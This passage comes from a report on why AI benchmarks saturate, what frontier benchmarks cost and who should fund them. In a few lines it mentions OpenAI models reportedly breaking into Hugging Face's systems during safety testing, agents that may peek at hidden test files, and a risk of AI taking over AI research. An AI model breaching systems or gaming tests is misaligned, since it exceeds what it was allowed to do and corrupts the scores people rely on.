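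Standard vocal ranges appear in textbooks, so that one case could be a good guess. But the researchers found similar signs on 9 of 63 tasks during ordinary work, compared with 1 of 63 for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so individual ones may be wrong. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) had earlier edited a task file to contradict one of these unstated rules, and K3.1 kept applying the old rule. Such behaviour makes it hard to distinguish training towards a test from leakage.

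There is little public evidence about tasks that developers buy. AI Engineer (2026) published notes on a conference talk that mention attempts to buy companies' Slack and Jira logs, which record how employees work. According to the notes, verification becomes less trustworthy when one supplier sells both the benchmark and the training data. The talk is a forecast about a market, so it doesn't show how much purchased tasks raise scores.

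Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's can be legitimate. If a developer buys realistic accounting tasks and its model becomes better at accounting, customers benefit and the higher score is deserved. But the score is misleading if the improvement disappears when someone renames the files.

Money gives developers more reason to train towards a test. Suppose a developer can gain five points either by improving its model in general or, much more cheaply, by training it on imitations of the test. An investor who sees only the score can't tell which it did and may reward both equally. Chan (2026) examines benchmarks and AI financing in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*, an August working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation.

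### Small sets can't show small differences

Even without leakage or special training, a test can no longer reliably rank the leading models once the gaps between their scores are smaller than the margin of error. If two models each answer all n items once and score around 90%, the smallest gap that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n).

| Items | Smallest gap that counts as real |
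|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 points |
| 500 | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points |
| 2,500 | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points |

A benchmark needs four times as many items to detect a gap half as large between two models' scores. Comparing the models item by item helps, but it can't make up for having very few items.

Scores vary less by chance near the ceiling, but the gaps between models shrink too. In data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five scores on MATH-500 ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five questions. At that level, two models' scores on a 500-question test must differ by about 1.4 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

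Agent benchmarks are especially exposed because each task takes so much work to build. By the same formula, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would need a gap of about ten points. Running each task three times reduces the luck in a single attempt but doesn't add tasks.

### What 60 benchmarks reveal about the causes

Akhtar and colleagues tested whether saturation in their 60 benchmarks was associated with age, size, format, language, how they were made, and whether the test set was public or private. They tested each property separately, then together in a regression. Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors. Public and private sets did not differ reliably in saturation, and expert-curated sets were less saturated than others of similar age.

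The result about size follows partly from how the saturation index is calculated. The index's error term shrinks as the test grows. In the earlier example of scores of 92% and 88%, going from 400 items to 40,000 would lower the index from 0.84 to about 0.17. The regression would therefore show a link between size and the index even if size had no effect on the scores. Larger tests do resolve smaller gaps between scores, but that follows from statistics alone.

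Calling age a predictor of saturation overstates the evidence. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant on its own. The sample may understate the effect because it favours benchmarks that developers often report, and they may already have stopped reporting old, saturated ones. For someone about to pay for a benchmark, the 42.9% figure matters more, because it shows that a new benchmark can saturate within two years.

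The researchers think a benchmark's age matters because developers keep optimising against the same target. This is plausible, but older benchmarks have also been exposed to everything else that changed in those years, including real progress in the models. The data are observational, so they can't separate the effect of optimisation from these other changes.

Expert curation looks more promising. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-curated benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But the researchers warn that age differences between the kinds of benchmark may explain part of the advantage. The ARC-AGI example has also dated quickly, given the 95.8% score on ARC-AGI-2. Good experts may help a benchmark last longer, but the study doesn't show funders how much longer.

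Several popular design choices made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as those with fixed options, and those with varied wording lasted no longer than those with fixed templates. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones. Frequently cited benchmarks were no more saturated than others once the researchers took age into account.

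### How a private set loses its value

The study based its conclusion about secrecy on only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would not have counted, by the usual 5% standard, as evidence that secrecy works. Because 31 of the 60 benchmarks were unsaturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated between 6% and 7% of the time.

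The researchers compared index values, which carry more information than a count of saturated benchmarks, but four is still far too few to support their statement that the data reject the hypothesis. The study found no benefit from secrecy, but it had little chance of finding one. Its more modest advice, that makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, is sound because a private set can lose its value in several ways.

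One reason public test sets saturate quickly is that developers learn what the hidden questions look like. *M-GATE* (2026) presents a multilingual test of grammar and translation that follows a common design, with a private test set, public rankings and a few published examples that aren't part of the test. Users need these examples to understand what the scores mean, but developers can also use them as a pattern for training tasks.

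Running the test also exposes the questions. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so a developer receives every question the first time its model takes the test. It doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model can often work out the answers. Developers may promise not to keep the questions or train on them, and *M-GATE* lists such guarantees among the proposed defences, but outsiders can rarely check whether developers keep these promises.

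Evaluators can keep test items hidden from a developer if the model's weights are downloadable, because they can run the model on their own machines. Once they send an item to a closed model, they can no longer be sure the developer hasn't seen it. They therefore need a new batch of items each time they want to check the developer's score with unseen items.

A private test set that never leaks can still saturate in a year, because secrecy doesn't stop models from improving or make a small test larger.

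### Matching the remedy to the cause

Regularly replacing leaked items limits how long any copy is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the benchmark will separate the leading models. LiveBench is updated regularly, yet in Akhtar and colleagues' data its top five models were only 1.09 points apart, at around 79%, and its saturation index was 0.99. Even if all of its 1,000 items count fully in the error term, the index is still about 0.70, on the border of "high". Since the scores are far from 100%, LiveBench may have stagnated, and new questions of the same kind won't necessarily help.

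LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that also adds new problems, is a weaker example. Its index was 0.77, but this falls almost to zero if all its items count fully. A funder shouldn't conclude from it that refreshing a benchmark fails.

Keeping test items secret also helps against leakage, and works best when the items are refreshed. Akhtar and colleagues suggest rotating hidden subsets, in which the evaluator regularly replaces part of a private test set. The evaluator can then publish the old items so that outsiders can check them for mistakes.

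If developers are training towards the test, they can imitate new items of the same kind as easily as the old ones. The evaluator should instead change the tasks, as Lo and Lo did, and publish the scores on both versions. Buyers can then see from the difference how much of a model's performance depends on familiar details. The evaluator must keep the altered tasks unpublished until the test, or developers will train on them too.

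When a benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models, it needs more questions that some of them pass and others fail. If they all pass the same 450 of 500 questions, their ranking depends on the other 50, and another thousand easy questions wouldn't affect it.

If models have outgrown the test, it needs harder tasks, and the extreme version is to use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses a benchmark made up of unsolved research problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. These problems have no known answers that could leak, and there is no known human score that a model could reach and make the test look finished.

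The drawback is that suitable problems are scarce. A set of a few dozen problems can't rank models that each solve two or three, and a problem can't be reused once it has been solved. Such a benchmark is better for showing that a model has done something new than for comparing products.

A saturated benchmark needs no remedy if models score highly simply because they have mastered the skill it tests. That conclusion requires sound items, equally high scores from leading models on fresh versions, scores that don't fall when the tasks change slightly, and a set large enough to reveal any difference that users would care about. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores on the renamed logic puzzles come close to meeting this standard for one narrow skill. A funder would learn little from paying for more puzzles of that kind and should spend the money on testing a different ability.

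## What a new frontier benchmark costs

The science benchmark GPQA cost roughly $100,000 to build in 2023, a price that shocked many academics. In 2026, the human baselines for one new set of long tasks would cost about $1 million, and staff at Epoch AI talk about benchmarks that cost millions.

### Writing and reviewing the items

Part of GPQA's cost went to checking its questions. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham recalls that many experts reviewed each question and that experts also tried questions outside their own fields, which showed, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard.

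Benchmarks of realistic office work cost more. OpenAI's GDPval uses 30 tasks from workers in each of 44 occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that these tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, or at least $379 each. Their figure is only a rough guide, because they are outside researchers who present their own benchmark as a cheaper alternative.

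Some benchmark items require expensive material. A client asked the evaluator EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of writing tasks around them. The flaws could also suddenly lose their value, because a flaw is no longer secret once the software's maker fixes it or somebody else publishes it.

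A funder can estimate the cost of review from the hours it takes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used at least six engineers for each problem. If each review took an hour and cost $100, review would cost at least $600 per problem, or $300,000 for a benchmark of 500 problems. A funder can save money by having two people review every problem and adding reviewers only when those two disagree.

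### Human baselines

If METR added 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and had two people complete each one, the work would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours. In early 2026 a METR researcher estimated that this would cost more than $1 million, or at least $312 an hour. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the tasks.

Failed attempts would raise the cost further. METR uses only the times of people who succeed, but it has to pay the others too. If a third of the attempts failed after the full 32 hours, 100 successes would take 4,800 paid hours and cost $1.5 million at the same rate.

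A baseline can be much cheaper if the tasks are short and need no rare skills. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents a benchmark of 110 tasks in which web agents gather information and organise it into documents. The researchers estimated that each task would take a person three hours. At $15 an hour, a baseline would cost $4,950 with one person per task and no platform fees. Even so, the researchers did not run a controlled human baseline. METR's baseline would cost about 200 times as much because it needs about ten times the hours at about twenty times the hourly pay.

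A fair comparison also requires giving people time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and interpreting AI experiments. It paid 24 researchers with directly relevant experience to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours each before starting. That is 96 to 384 hours in total, which would cost about $30,000 to $120,000 at $312 an hour.

At least two experts attempted each *TasteVal* task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so hiring more experts can only raise it. A developer that wants its model to look superhuman therefore has a reason to pay for fewer experts, and a funder should set the number before anyone sees the models' results.

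### Running the models

The best public accounts of running costs come from agent benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition collected many of them in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The largest project in the collection is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. The average run cost less than $2, but the number of runs made the total high.

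In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One evaluation costs about $9,500, including roughly $8,000 to run the agent's model and $1,320 for a smaller model to grade the work. Grading with OpenAI's o1 instead would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. One full run cost an estimated $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Running all 15 models cost about $56,000, 55% of it for GPT-6 Astra. A budget based on the average cost per model would have been far too small for GPT-6 Astra, the model most readers wanted to know about.

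| Benchmark | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one attempt at each task | About $40,000 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, including grading | About $9,500 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One model, 77 tasks, one attempt at each | $285 to $30,581 |

In the third benchmark, between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved. Running GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved one. Failed runs last longer, and each step costs more than the one before because the software sends the model the whole history again. Many developers charge less for text that the model has already processed. Li and colleagues left out this discount, so the real bills may have been lower.

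Longer tasks make runs even more expensive. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. One attempt at a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other programming benchmarks stop a run once it has cost $1 to $10.

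A low token limit saves money but can also lower the score. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge for them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, measured how much models improve when they can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take a person an hour use millions of tokens, while a week's work can use billions. Token use grows roughly in line with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

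On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. This horizon is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. An evaluator using the lower limit could have greatly underestimated a model's capability without knowing it. AISI recommends finding the lowest token limit above which more computation no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. A funder can ask for this check on a sample of tasks before agreeing to a spending limit.

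The cost of running models on a benchmark also changes from year to year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the newest leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and used more tokens. An evaluator that spends $10,000 on testing a leading model today might need $30,000 to $180,000 to test its successor a year later. The range is wide and the data end in November 2025, but a flat annual budget for model runs is a mistake.

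Prices also rose during 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a full run of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, compared with $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. The increase would have been 64% if Anthropic had not cut its price for text the model has already processed.

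### Repeats, security and corrections

Most of the prices above cover one attempt at each task. Eight attempts per task would raise the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of a full evaluation of GPT-6 Astra by Li and colleagues' method from $30,581 to about $245,000.

Running each task several times is worth paying for if users need to rely on the model. The EvalEval Coalition cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. A company that saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the agent's consistency. If the only aim is to rank models, the money may be better spent on more tasks.

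Security covers keeping test items secret and keeping the model contained. For *MirrorCode*, Epoch AI cuts the model off from the internet, hides some of the tests and holds back three of the 25 programs as a private test set. Li and colleagues checked successful runs for signs that an agent had seen hidden test files. In July 2026, Axios reported that during safety testing, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A cybersecurity benchmark in particular needs a budget for security engineers and a secure place to run the models, as well as the fees for using them.

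Evaluators pay for corrections twice, first to repair the tasks and then to rerun the models. Li and colleagues fixed faults in an earlier version of their benchmark, including three that had prevented some tasks from producing scores, and replaced the affected results. At their average cost of $48.41 per attempt, rerunning ten repaired tasks once on all 15 models would cost about $7,300.

Replacing benchmark tasks costs much more than rerunning old ones if each new task needs a human baseline. Replacing a fifth of the 50 long METR tasks would take 640 hours of successful human work and cost $200,000. A funder who did this every six months would spend $400,000 a year on baselines alone.

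### The cost of each useful month

Since benchmarks wear out, a funder should compare what they cost for each month they remain useful. If construction costs C, the useful life is L months, and running and maintenance cost r a month, then

monthly cost = C / L + r

If a benchmark costs $1 million to build and lasts 24 months, its construction cost works out to about $42,000 per month of use. If it lasts only eight months, the monthly figure rises to $125,000. Both lifetimes are realistic. Epoch AI's Burnham argues that GPQA took about two years to saturate, while SWE-bench Pro lost most of its range in eight months.

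If a smaller benchmark would answer the same question for $300,000 and last six months, it would cost $50,000 a month. The $1 million benchmark would cost the same per month if it lasted 20 months, so it is the better buy if it lasts 24 months and a much worse one if it lasts eight. A funder who isn't confident that it will last at least 20 months should choose the smaller one.

Running costs can change this comparison. If an evaluator tests one model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra every month, with three attempts at each of Li and colleagues' tasks, the monthly running cost r is about $92,000. The $1 million benchmark then costs about $134,000 a month in total if it lasts 24 months and $217,000 if it lasts eight. Tripling its life reduces the monthly cost by only 38%, compared with 67% when construction is the only expense. For a benchmark like this, making runs cheaper may save more than making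 the benchmark last longer.

Slow construction also shortens a benchmark's useful life, because models keep improving while people write the tasks. Suppose a $1 million benchmark would be hard enough to be useful until 14 months after work begins. If it takes six months to build, it has eight useful months left. Building it in three months for the same total cost would leave 11, reducing the construction cost per useful month from $125,000 to about $91,000. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, guesses that AI tools already double the speed of the work, though he is very unsure of the figure.

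Burnham recommends publishing a few of the harder tasks early to see how models do. A funder of the METR-style suite could start with five of the 50 tasks, whose baselines would cost about $100,000. If the leading models solved nearly all five, the funder could cancel the rest and save $900,000. It could save even more by running the models before paying for any baselines. Five tasks are too few to predict the final score, but enough to show that a benchmark is far too easy. A funder that wants to use the five tasks in the final benchmark should test them privately.

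Comparing benchmarks by cost per month is fair only if they measure the same ability. A cheap set of science questions can't show whether a model could do a week of programming, however long the set takes to saturate. The measure also leaves out what people learn when a benchmark saturates immediately, which Burnham considers useful in itself. A government worried about a dangerous ability might reasonably pay $125,000 a month for a few months of warning, while a company choosing an office assistant probably wouldn't.

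### What lowers the bill, and by how much

Evaluators save the most by using fewer items, but mainly on tests made of short questions. The EvalEval Coalition cites research which found that HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, could be run with 100 to 200 times less computation and produce nearly the same ranking. Another project reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

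Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to drop. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight of them and proposed keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed but less than 0.05 when one in twenty does. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of an evaluation by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5.

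The remaining tasks ranked agents well but predicted their full scores poorly, so the shortened version can be used to compare models but not to certify how well they perform. In a test with agent software that had not been used to select the tasks, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

Ndzomga's method also needs full results from 5 to 15 agents to be reliable, and a sudden jump in agents' ability can make its selection of tasks useless. If a benchmark lasts eight months, the shorter version may be ready too late to save money on many models.

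For long tasks, the savings could be larger than Ndzomga estimates. He assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks, but his rule drops tasks that nearly every agent fails, and Li and colleagues found that failed runs are the most expensive. However, evaluators will need those tasks when better models arrive. They can leave the tasks out of routine runs but should keep them and try them on each new leading model.

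Time limits involve a similar trade-off. In Li and colleagues' runs, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks. Stopping there would have barely affected GPT-6 Astra, which solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the hour, but Hunyuan hy4 would have fallen from fourth place to ninth, partly because it takes much longer per step. An evaluator could therefore stop after an hour if it were interested only in the leader, but not if it published a full ranking.

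Running a model at a lower effort setting can save money with little loss in score. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on its index at the highest setting and 65 at the next one down, which cost 28% less per task. Leaving out part of a benchmark's work can also reduce its cost. A cheaper version of PaperBench doesn't run the agent's code, which halves the cost of the attempts and reduces grading from $66 to $10 per paper, but it no longer tests whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

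Sharing logs would keep organisations from paying for the same runs. A log records everything an agent did, so researchers can study its mistakes without running it again. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the sharing project it recommends, claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and the claim looks too strong. Using every result twice would halve the cost per use, which is no better than the smallest savings from item selection on agent benchmarks.

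Sharing logs is still cheap and worth requiring in a grant. But logs from a private test set reveal its items, so the evaluator should release them only when it retires those items. And someone who doubts a developer's result will also doubt the developer's log, so they need to run the model again.

Automatic item generation reduces construction costs the most. *EnactToM* (2026) uses an AI agent to write tasks that test whether models can keep track of what others know. Each attempt at writing a task costs $0.74, but filters reject most attempts, so each task that survives takes about 13 attempts and costs $9.70. This is about a fortieth of the estimated cost of a GDPval task.

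Cheaper questions may not measure the same thing as expensive ones. Wan and colleagues generated work questions for less than $1,000 in total. They also had questions from real users for 20 kinds of work, and there the two sets ranked models similarly but not identically, with an average correlation of 0.67. They acknowledge that GDPval has better tasks and is a better test of frontier abilities. They also left out some expensive frontier models to save money, so their results don't show whether the cheap questions can separate the best current models.

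Li and colleagues' benchmark includes both generated and handmade tasks. For 30 of the tasks, they automatically ran a working scientific or engineering program under different settings and asked models to reproduce its behaviour from examples. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these at launch, but only 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which people had designed individually. The generated tasks therefore already left little room for the best model to improve. Some of the unsolved handmade tasks may be faulty, though, so the gap probably overstates how much harder they are.

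### Whether expert judgment is the scarce input

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that the main limit on new benchmarks is the supply of people who can write very hard test items. In the paper's model, an item best separates the leading AI systems when its difficulty is close to what those systems can do. As the systems improve, the useful items become harder, and fewer people can write them. Writers need deep knowledge of a field, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Hiring thousands of less expert writers would mostly produce more items that the systems can already answer.

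Esposito is chief economist at micro1, according to Esposito and Zhang's page on the company's website. Micro1 recruits, vets and supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, so it benefits if developers and funders believe expert judgment is scarce and worth a high price. The paper's evidence on pay also comes from micro1's platform.

Esposito and Zhang assume, but do not prove, that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. In their model, the rising cost of replacing a benchmark follows from that assumption. Testing it would require tracking the cost of an accepted item over several generations of AI models.

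The pay data offer some support. More than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that buyers pay extra for difficult judgment. But the data come from one company, cover training work as well as evaluation, and don't show whether the premium grows as models improve. They could also understate how scarce experts are, because the best ones may not work on such platforms.

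Even if the premium is entirely due to scarcity, it is too small to explain the rise in benchmark prices. Paying 50% more per hour raises a $1 million baseline to $1.5 million, while moving from three-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks multiplies the hours per task by more than ten. Expert time is a large expense, but most of the increase comes from needing more hours per task rather than from higher pay. Scarce judgment also can't explain the $30,581 cost of running GPT-6 Astra on 77 existing tasks.

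Epoch AI provides better support for Esposito and Zhang, because it doesn't supply expert labour to developers. Burnham says that the bottleneck in building FrontierMath: Open Problems was finding suitable ideas. Each problem had to be unsolved and interesting, with an answer that a computer could check, and AI systems weren't very good at finding such problems. Burnham also reviewed every problem himself, so his time limited how fast the set could grow, and spending more to bring in mathematicians wouldn't have removed that limit.

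*MirrorCode* shows that some hard tasks need less of this judgment. Its builders use existing programs and choose larger ones to increase the difficulty, so nobody has to invent each problem. Adamczewski says the project could have used more engineers, who are easier to hire than people with ideas for unsolved mathematics problems. This approach works because a computer can check whether the new program behaves like the old one. A benchmark of legal advice or medical diagnosis has no such check, so its budget will depend much more on finding good experts.

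## Who benefits from a benchmark and who should pay for it

A benchmark that costs $1 million and lasts only eight months may still be worth the money, because people who paid nothing for it use its scores too. They have little reason to pay, though, so a benchmark can be hard to fund even when everyone wants it.

### Why nobody wants to pay alone

In economics, a public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that its owner can't stop anyone from using. Esposito and Zhang argue that a frontier benchmark becomes a public good once it serves as a public standard. Researchers, regulators and companies that buy AI all read the same scores, whoever paid for them.

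Suppose a benchmark costs $2 million. Six developers would each gain $0.5 million from it, perhaps by finding their models' weaknesses sooner, and the public would gain $3 million from better purchases and earlier warnings. The benchmark would be worth $6 million, three times its cost, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $1.5 million.

Suppose a new benchmark costs $2 million and is worth $500,000 to each of six developers. If all six split the cost equally, each would pay about $333,000 and have a net gain of about $167,000. If one dropped out, the other five would pay $400,000 each and still gain $100,000, while the sixth would gain the full $500,000 without paying. With only four payers, each would break even. Every developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and the benchmark may never get built.

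Esposito and Zhang describe the general case with α, the share of a benchmark's total value that its payer keeps. In the example, a single developer keeps $0.5 million out of $6 million, so its α is 1/12. It would stop improving the benchmark once another dollar of spending added less than $12 of value to the world, even though the world would benefit from more spending as long as each extra dollar added more than a dollar of value. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α for real benchmarks and list it among the questions that still need data, so they can explain why spending falls short but not by how much.

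It also doesn't predict a shortage of every kind of benchmark. Suppose one of the six developers could design the test so that its own model came first, and expected $3 million in extra profit as a result. It would pay the $2 million, and everyone else would get a worse guide to how the models compare. Esposito and Zhang expect companies to produce too many flattering benchmarks and too few independent ones.

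### Public items wear out, private ones need trust

A public test set becomes less useful as more people use it, because its items leak into training data. Keeping the items private slows this, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, whether the answers are right, or whether whoever paid for the test helped choose the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that paywalled tests limit who can use them and depend on trust in their owners.

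Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose hiding a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) but publishing its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). The SAT, a US college admission exam, works roughly like this. Its owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades. An AI benchmark needs stricter secrecy than the SAT, because students forget most of an exam, while a developer can log every question its model receives.

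Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which keeping the scoring weights secret improves developers' behaviour. If developers know that coding makes up 80% of a score, they will concentrate on coding. If they know only that either coding or writing will make up 80%, cautious developers have to work on both. In the model, this can beat any open scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. But secrecy also hides any influence the payer had over the weights, so somebody independent needs to see them.

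Secrecy doesn't always help users, either. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and, by the end, 13 benchmarks. Withholding the items and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. The researchers set the market's rules themselves and treat the results as hypotheses. Three of them also worked on the proposal to keep content private, which this result complicates.

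A benchmark needs continued funding even if its test items are kept secret. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark with validity B this year has validity (1 − δ)B + A next year, where δ is the share lost to better models and leaked items, and A is what renewal adds. With invented values of δ = 0.4 and A = 15, validity settles at A/δ, or 37.5. If hiding the items cuts δ to 0.25, it settles at 60. If the payer stops funding renewal, A drops to 0 and validity falls towards zero in both cases, though more slowly when the items are hidden.

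### Charging the developers

Developers have the most obvious duty to pay, because they use the scores to sell their models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get good scores.

Developers also create risks that other people bear. In the AXRP podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein said that METR worries most about AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up sharply. This could concentrate power in one organisation and make it harder to tell whether a system is safe. Developers should pay for testing these risks for the same reason that a factory that might pollute a river should pay for testing the water.

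A developer that pays for a benchmark should not control its design, just as a factory should not choose where inspectors take samples. But the developer may want a say, and Esposito and Zhang's model suggests that this temptation grows with how much depends on the score and how easily the payer can influence the evaluator. Developers would then try hardest to shape the benchmarks that matter most to regulators and investors.

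Developers can pay for a benchmark without controlling it. A regulator could charge each of them a fee and pass the money to an evaluator they can't dismiss. Pooled funds are an attempt to do something similar without a law. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators have already proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. Such conditions help, but a developer that pays voluntarily can still stop paying after a bad result. A compulsory fee prevents this, but a government would have to impose it.

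### Charging taxpayers

Half of the value in the invented example goes to the public, so a government could justify paying the whole $2 million to bring its citizens $3 million. Esposito and Zhang want public institutes to build and maintain frontier benchmarks, with legal protection from the companies they test. One precedent is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' face-recognition software on hidden data and publishes detailed results, as Truong and colleagues describe.

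ARC Prize proposes a smaller role for the state. An office within NIST or another agency would keep a portfolio of benchmarks and report regularly to policymakers, while outside organisations would do much of the work in partnership with the government.

But the public in the example lives in many countries. If one country's citizens receive a fifth of the $3 million, their government would spend $2 million to gain them $600,000, so it would have the same reason to wait as the developers. Governments also aren't neutral about AI companies. ARC Prize's first recommendation to the US government was to assert American leadership in AI standards, and an agency with that aim may be slow to pick tasks that foreign models do best on.

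Governments can address the first problem by splitting the cost. A country can also pay alone for tests that mostly benefit that country, such as tests of its language, laws or medical guidelines. Favouritism is still possible, depending on who inside the government chooses the tasks.

### Benchmarks instead of national AI companies

A proposal published online in April 2026 argues that countries such as France, Canada and India are wasting money on national AI companies and computing centres that can't catch up with the leaders. It recommends that they instead build benchmarks for the things they care about and require a minimum score before anyone can sell an AI product there. According to the proposal, developers would then spend their own billions on improving their products, and the plan would cost about 1% as much as current ones and work roughly 100 times better.

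The 1% is too low even by the proposal's own figures. Its minimum programme costs $100 million over five years, which is 8% of the $1.25 billion it cites for India's national AI mission. According to the proposal, a country could also pay under $1 million for a benchmark, but its main example, a French medical test of 3,000 questions, would cost $10 million to $20 million to build and $2 million to $3 million a year to maintain.

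Some benchmarks are cheaper. Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected to give $0.3 million to $3 million per grant in its first call for benchmarks. Rein told AXRP that the human baselines for METR's main early set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a test used to decide what hospitals may buy needs far more checking than one used to rank models on a leaderboard.

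The proposal also plans for a useful life of five to seven years. Even MMLU lasted only about four, and Artificial Analysis retired the full Humanity's Last Exam in under two. Over six years, the French test would cost $22 million to $38 million if the original version lasted, or $42 million to $78 million if France had to rebuild it every two years. Even the higher range is far below the CAD 890 million that Canada has set aside for a single supercomputer, so the claim that benchmarks are comparatively cheap is still correct.

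The claim that benchmarks cause models to improve has much weaker support. Scores on famous benchmarks did rise after publication, but some of that rise would have happened anyway as models improved. The proposal also cites a science test in Hausa, a West African language, on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% and the later GPT-4o scored 71.4%. OpenAI and outside researchers prepared that test for the report on GPT-4o, so it probably came too late to cause the improvement. A fairer trial would compare progress in languages that gained a benchmark with progress in similar languages that didn't.

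Requiring a minimum score would give developers a stronger motive if the market is worth entering. France might get a better medical model this way, but developers might stay out of a smaller country. The rule would also turn the benchmark into a certificate, and somebody would first have to show that higher scores lead to better care. The proposal doesn't say what the factor of 100 measures. As it concedes, national computing centres also give a country some physical control over its AI services, which a benchmark can't do.

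Money may not be the main obstacle. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), which proposes a hub for regional benchmarks, identifies access to the necessary expertise as the binding constraint on their supply. A government could sensibly begin with one test and no sales rule, and see whether developers respond before committing $100 million.

### Charging philanthropies or the users of the scores

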